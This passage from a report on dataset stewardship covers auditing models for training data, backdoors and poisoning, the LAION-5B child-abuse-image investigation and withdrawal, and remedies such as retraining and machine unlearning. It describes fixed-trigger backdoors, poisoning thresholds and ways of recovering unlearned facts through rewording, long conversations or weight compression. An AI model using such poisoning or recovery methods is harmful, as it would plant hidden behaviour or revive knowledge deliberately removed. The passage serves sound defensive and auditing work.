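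Small shifts in a model's answers are hard to measure. If two models each pick either of two answers about half the time, an auditor needs roughly 10,000 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference between them. The auditor should also train each version several times, because two models trained on identical data still differ a little.

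Small trial models take little compute to train, but their results can be misleading. In the carmaker experiment, the shift varied with a model's size and with instruction tuning. A steward should therefore test models of more than one size, both before and after post-training. The tests should include tasks in which the model has to act, as in the trading-ship experiment.

Audits should also cover subjects outside the dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which extra training on biomedical papers reduced a model's prediction error on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. The same training raised its error from 1.19 to 1.63 on the kind of text it had originally learned from. An auditor who tested only biomedicine would have missed that increase.

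Outsiders can rarely run this kind of test on a commercial model, because they have no copy trained without the data. If the developer kept a copy from just before it added the dataset, an auditor could compare it with the later version. But developers usually mix many datasets, so the comparison may not isolate that dataset's effect.

### Tracing an answer back to its source

When a model gives a suspicious answer, an auditor who has the full training data can search it for the same words. Infini-gram, a search system for very large text collections, can count how often any phrase occurs. Shi and colleagues used it to check that their supposedly unseen texts were in fact unseen. They broke each text into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and discarded it if 20% or more of the runs appeared in the training data.

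An auditor could also start from a model's answer and search the training data for documents that share long runs of text with it. This would find the source of a news article the model had recited. It would find nothing useful if the model preferred Citroën to Renault, because that preference could come from thousands of comments with no long phrase in common. It would also miss the lists of numbers that passed a preference for owls from one model to another.

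A match between a model's answer and a document in the dataset doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same claim elsewhere. To test this, the auditor would have to train a model without the suspected documents and see whether the answer changed.

Exact search is most useful for backdoors with a fixed trigger. If a scan recovers the trigger phrase, a steward can search the dataset for it to find the poisoned documents, then use their provenance records to identify other items from the same source. Detecting the backdoor in one model could protect every developer who uses the dataset.

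### Proofs of training

Canaries can show that a developer used a dataset, but not that it used nothing else. A *proof of training* could show both. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the data and the starting weights. Like a hash, the commitment reveals nothing useful but prevents anyone from swapping the data later. During training, software produces a mathematical proof that each change to the weights follows from the committed data and the declared method. The proof is "zero-knowledge", which means an auditor can check it without seeing the data or the weights.

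Proving training steps is very slow. The largest network in Liang's comparison of such systems has 10.1 million parameters, and Kaizen, the system that handles it, needs 882 seconds to prove one step. The Pythia models that Wang's team audited took 143,000 steps to train. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many steps would take four years, even for a network that is a small fraction of the size of a useful language model.

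Fine-tuning is easier to verify when the developer trains only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, or about five to nine hours for 1,000 steps. An auditor can check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. The system can also prove that a developer kept to a quota, such as a maximum share of data from one source, but it does not show what the model learned before fine-tuning.

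Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving a test result instead of the training. The auditor chooses how to score the model, and the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor reveals the test questions only after this commitment, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then returns the score with a proof that it came from those weights. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the results.

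A steward could combine such a certificate with a canary, since the certificate alone does not establish what the model trained on. The developer would commit to its weights, the steward would then reveal the 1,000 strings, and the developer would prove how much probability the model assigns to each one. Even if each string were as long as the full-length inputs Liang's team timed, the proofs would take roughly 11 to 16 hours for one of the smaller models. This would let a company take the canary test without showing its weights to anyone, though nobody appears to have tried it yet.

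None of these proofs shows that the data was safe, any more than a matching hash does.

### Who can demand access

The most informative audits generally need the most access:

| Audit | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Style comparison, simple behavioural tests | The model's outputs |
| Membership inference, dataset inference, canaries | The probabilities the model assigns to chosen text |
| Membership inference with reference models | The same, plus the training method and enough computing power to repeat it many times |
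| Most backdoor scans | The weights |
| Before-and-after tests | The dataset and the means to train on it, or saved copies of the model |
| Tracing answers | The full training data |
| Proof of training | The developer's cooperation from the start, but not the data or weights |

A steward of controlled data can require an audit in the contract that users sign. NIH, for example, could ask for a canary test before letting approved users share a model. A steward of open data has much less power to require one, since licence conditions are usually lost as the data passes from one developer to the next.

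Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and cases such as *New York Times v. OpenAI* have created much of the interest in proving what a model trained on. But a court can act only after someone sues, and few stewards of free datasets could afford to. Regulators could act earlier. If disclosure laws covered exact dataset versions, stewards would rarely need membership tests. Tests for backdoors would still require the model's weights, and legislators would have to give regulators clear authority to demand them.

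Large customers may be able to get results sooner. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. A health service or defence ministry could refuse to buy a model that had not passed such a test, though a single hospital would probably have too little bargaining power.

Developers can reasonably object to handing over weights, because the weights are their most valuable asset and could leak. An auditor could instead work inside the developer's systems and take away only the results, much as researchers analyze data on a biobank's platform. The developer would need to commit to the weights before the audit, so that it could not show the auditor one model and sell another.

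Auditing models whose weights anyone can download requires no permission. The steward of a widely used dataset could scan the most popular of these models now and search its own data for any trigger it found.

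## Correcting and withdrawing a dataset after release

By the time a steward finds poisoned or illegal material in a dataset, other people may have copied the dataset, merged it into their own and trained models on it. To undo the damage completely, the steward would have to stop new downloads, reach every copy and derived dataset, and get developers to deal with the models.

Even stopping new downloads can be hard. When a publisher asks Common Crawl to remove its articles, the nonprofit leaves them out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools, but they stay in the files it has already published. Its director, Skrenta (2025), explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that editing those files would break their integrity. The New York Times asked for removal in July 2023 and believed that Common Crawl had complied. According to PPC Land, The Atlantic later investigated and found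 many of the newspaper's articles still in the archive. Skrenta denies misleading publishers. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that a trade association pressed Common Crawl in April 2026 to honour 20 publishers' requests. By June, US publishers wanted it to delete its archive of their work (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

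Skrenta has a point about integrity, because an edited file would no longer match the hash that researchers recorded for it. But Common Crawl could issue a corrected file under a new version number and stop serving the old one. Under its present practice, anyone who downloads the archive in bulk would still receive a poisoned comment from the cycling club's page, even after the club reported it.

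### The search of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions, parts of which developers used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators. LAION, a German nonprofit, made the dataset and filtered it for illegal content. But one of its engineers had conceded in an online chat that there was "no guarantee" the filters had caught everything, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*. Nobody had measured how much they missed, partly because it is illegal for most people to search for child abuse images.

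David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began a search in September 2023, after an outsider reported suspicious content. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel describes how the team avoided handling the images:

1. The team sent the addresses of images that LAION's own software had rated as probably explicit to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA compares an image's perceptual hash with those of known abuse images.
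2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches.
3. The team used the confirmed matches to find related images and sent those to PhotoDNA too. It also ran a classifier designed to recognise abuse images that nobody had yet catalogued, and the Canadian centre reviewed the top results.
4. Finally, the team compared the exact hashes in LAION's records with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

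The team examined more than 32 million entries, or about one in 180, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. The true number was probably higher. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, so developers who downloaded the images earlier may have collected some that investigators could no longer see. Thiel guessed that there were two to five times as many as the team found.

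### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report, and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected material. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks. The complaint is fair, since an early private warning would have let LAION withdraw the dataset sooner and prepare instructions for its users.

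Thiel had expected to delete only the bad links and publish the rest, but anyone could then have used a public list of the changes to find abuse images. So LAION removed far more than it needed to. Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version released on 30 August 2024, leaves out 2,236 links that matched lists of known or suspected abuse images, along with about 65 million other entries that LAION's software rated as probably explicit and whose text raised suspicion. A stricter version leaves out 176 million. Developers with an old copy can delete everything missing from the new one without learning which links were illegal.

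Records that a dataset steward keeps for one purpose may later be needed for another. In early 2023, LAION computed hashes of its images to guard against the swapped images that Carlini and colleagues warned about. It later found the 2,236 links by comparing those hashes with more than 16 million from child protection groups, so its staff never had to open an image.

LAION cites 2,236 as an upper bound to dismiss estimates of many thousands, but that figure covers only material that its partners' hashes could match. Exact hashes miss resized pictures, and no hash list includes images that investigators have never seen. Thiel supplied 3,114 hashes, but they matched only 1,714 entries. Removing 65 million other entries probably caught some of the images that the hashes missed, but nobody knows how many.

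### The models trained on the original

Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models. Thousands of them were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version trained on a broad selection of LAION's images, including explicit ones. People had used such models to make fake nude pictures of schoolchildren. Thiel's report recommended that hosting sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless they had safety measures.

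An older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed it the day before LAION published the cleaned dataset. A researcher had asked Runway about the model days earlier, but the company described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models. The removal made the model harder for newcomers to find but did not affect copies people had already downloaded or models they had built from it.

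Retraining on the cleaned dataset would not necessarily have solved the problem either. In a report quoted by 404 Media, Thiel is cautious about how much the illegal images affected the models, because a model that has learned from legal pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two. A developer who wants to prevent this has to separate those subjects in the training data, which involves much more than deleting 2,236 links.

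### Withdrawn data that stays in use

The LAION case was unusual because the steward explained the withdrawal and published a replacement. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied two datasets that their makers had withdrawn in April 2019 after criticism over privacy: MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's set of celebrity faces, and DukeMTMC, video of people on Duke University's campus. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cited them, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or something derived from it 54 times in 2020, the year after the withdrawal, and DukeMTMC 73 times, which suggests totals of roughly 270 and 365 uses that year.

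Most of this use was through derivatives. Peng and colleagues found five datasets that still contained MS-Celeb-1M images and 20 GitHub projects that still offered models trained on them. The original dataset was also available on two file-sharing and archive sites. Microsoft had said only that it took the dataset down because "the research challenge is over", which gave users no reason to stop using it. It also took down the licence, which had forbidden redistribution, so people who found a copy could no longer easily check the terms.

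*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 Peng's team had originally found. Use may have declined, but the researchers searched by name and would have missed projects that did not mention the dataset.

*Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, an October 2025 report by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, identified nearly 680 known or suspected images of child abuse and similar harmful material among some 700,000 pictures in another collection, NudeNet. That is about one in 1,000, a more worrying rate than the one in 2.6 million for the links LAION removed. Researchers used NudeNet to build tools that detect explicit images, and anyone could download it from June 2019 until the centre sent the hosting site a removal notice. More than 250 academic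 works cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. Of 50 that the centre examined, 13 used the pictures and 29 used the classifier, so a notice that mentioned only the pictures would have missed most of the users.

Official corrections also often fail to reach training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimates that peS2o, a widely used collection of scientific papers, contains about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. In a dataset of EU law, 1,989 of 2,082 passages that the EU had officially corrected still had the original error. One AI model did nearly all the reading and checking for the study, so the finer classifications are uncertain.

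Gracia proposes adding to each record a field that points to the correction. This takes little work because the EU and the main registry of scientific papers already publish this information in a form that programs can read. When five models had to choose between the original and corrected versions of a legal passage, they picked the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. Once the prompt labelled and dated each version, the four larger models picked the corrected one at least 99% of the time. Gracia did not test whether labels in training data would work as well.

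### Remedies for a trained model

| Remedy | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the bad data | The harm is serious and the steward has found nearly all of the data | Cost, and any bad data that nobody found |
| Machine unlearning | Retraining is too expensive and the developer controls access to the model | The behaviour may come back |
| Withdraw the model from hosting sites | The model does more harm than good | Existing copies keep working |
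| Do nothing | The data had little effect, or the developer can correct answers in other ways | The steward may have misjudged the effect |

Retraining gives the cleanest result, but it would take weeks for a model like Olmo 3, and any undiscovered poison left in the data can restore the backdoor. *Potion* (2024) describes this problem for small image classifiers with 0.2% to 2% of their data poisoned. For a language model trained on billions of pages, removing only some of the poison might be enough. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor, so a steward who found 150 out of 250 might have removed enough, though an attacker could counter this by planting more documents than needed.

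Machine unlearning changes a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that removing the data's influence from the weights is not the same as suppressing unwanted outputs. A method that only suppresses outputs may leave the knowledge in the model for someone to recover.

Recent tests suggest that facts a model seems to have unlearned can often be recovered. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on facts about 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to make it forget two of them. All four did well on a standard test. But when another model kept rewording the questions, for example as role play or multiple choice, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the answers leaked some of the forgotten facts, compared with 87.5% without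 unlearning. The exact rates are uncertain, because the automatic grader counted even partial leaks and people who checked ten of its decisions agreed with only seven. The small gap between the models before and after unlearning is still discouraging. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, likewise found that longer conversations could often bring back knowledge that seemed to be gone.

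Forgotten material can also return without anyone trying to recover it. Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights to 4 bits each, which makes it smaller and faster. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, did this to models that had passed an unlearning test. With one method, accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 0.8% to 15.1%, and with another from 2.8% to 26.2%. Their explanation is roughly:

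accuracy after rounding ≤ accuracy before rounding + κδ

Here δ is the size of the rounding error and κ measures how sensitive the model's forgetting is to small changes in its weights. Ordinary unlearning leaves κ large, so a small change can undo it. Rounding to 8 bits causes a much smaller error and restored none of the forgotten data.

Khan and Sohel's own method kept accuracy on the forgotten questions at about 4% after compression. But accuracy on the questions the model was supposed to remember fell to about 5%, compared with more than 50% for most other methods, so the model was nearly useless. The unlearning changed a small set of added weights, and the 4-bit effect disappeared when the team merged these into the main model before compressing it.

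Newer methods may do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that after 4-bit compression, a model still reproduced little of its forgotten text word for word, but its score for knowing the content of a set of news articles rose from about 19 to 29. For image generators, *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) describes a method that resists recovery much better than methods that target a single keyword, while *VisualErase* (2026) cites an attack that recovers erased subjects without a text prompt.

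Unlearning is also unreliable against poison. *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type of attack, even when the developer knew which items were poisoned. A company that runs a model on its own servers could reasonably use unlearning as a stopgap, because it can watch for leaks and add other filters. Unlearning is a poor basis for declaring a downloadable model safe, since anyone can compress the model or query it for as long as they like.

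Doing nothing is sometimes right, because a retracted paper or a superseded law among billions of documents rarely justifies retraining a model. A chatbot can also avoid the error by looking up the current text. The developer should still record the decision and the reason, so that someone can revisit it if the effect proves larger than expected.

### How a recall could work

Suppose a steward discovers 250 poisoned comments in version 12 of a dataset that it releases only to registered users. A workable recall would go like this:

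1. **Stop the downloads.** On the first day, the steward blocks version 12 and uses its manifests to find every other version with the same comments.
2. **Identify the users.** The register lists who downloaded each version and how to reach them. Users must have agreed in advance to report any dataset or model they pass on, so the steward can trace those too.
3. **Send a notice.** Within three days, every user receives the affected version numbers, the reason, the hashes of the bad items and clear instructions. The steward posts a public notice where the dataset used to be and leaves the licence and documentation online.
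4. **Publish a replacement.** Version 13 leaves out the comments. If a list of what changed would itself be dangerous, the steward hides the bad items among many harmless ones, as LAION did.
5. **Set deadlines.** Users might have a week to stop training on version 12, a month to replace their copies, and two months to test any model trained on it and report the results. For illegal images, the steward should demand deletion at once.
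6. **Collect deletion certificates.** A responsible person at each institution signs a statement that lists the copies destroyed, including backups, and any derived datasets and models that remain.
7. **Follow up.** The steward audits a few users at random, and suspends those who don't reply from receiving new versions.

Most datasets lack the infrastructure needed to identify which dataset a paper used and to tell users that a dataset has been withdrawn. Peng and colleagues checked how 38 datasets were managed and found that none had a permanent identifier. In 42 of 446 cases, they could not work out which dataset a paper had used. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that there is no standard process for withdrawal, and suggests that hosting sites display a withdrawal notice on the dataset's old page. Hosting sites suit this role because they outlast most research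 projects.

A deletion certificate makes one person answerable and helps the steward identify which models are a concern, but it does not prove that the data was deleted. Many institutions have still not confirmed to UK Biobank that they deleted its data, so a steward should follow up on certificates while a project is active and the user still wants something from the steward.

Deleting every copy would also prevent outsiders from studying what went wrong. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an early audit of LAION's smaller dataset, argued against withdrawal for this reason and preferred a more restrictive licence. The steward could keep one copy of poisoned text in a secure environment for approved researchers, but only organisations with legal authority should keep any copy of child abuse images.

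### What open release makes impossible

If anyone can download a dataset anonymously, the steward has no list of users to notify and cannot set them enforceable deadlines. Nor can it know how many copies remain, stop people from sharing them, or find all the models trained on them. LAION now asks people for their affiliation before they download its cleaned dataset, but the dataset's Apache 2.0 licence lets them share it with people who never registered.

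After an open release, a steward can still publish a notice and a clean version, and ask hosting sites to remove old copies. It could also publish a signed list of recalled hashes, mixed with harmless ones where necessary, that download and training programs would check automatically. This would reach developers the steward has never heard of, provided the makers of popular tools turned the check on by default.

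Datasets made of links are easier to correct in one respect, because once a website deletes an illegal image, nobody can download it from that address, however many copies of the list exist. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how researchers reported the addresses they found to child protection groups so that the images could be removed. Text datasets contain the text itself, so deleting a poisoned comment from the cycling club's website would leave every existing copy unchanged.
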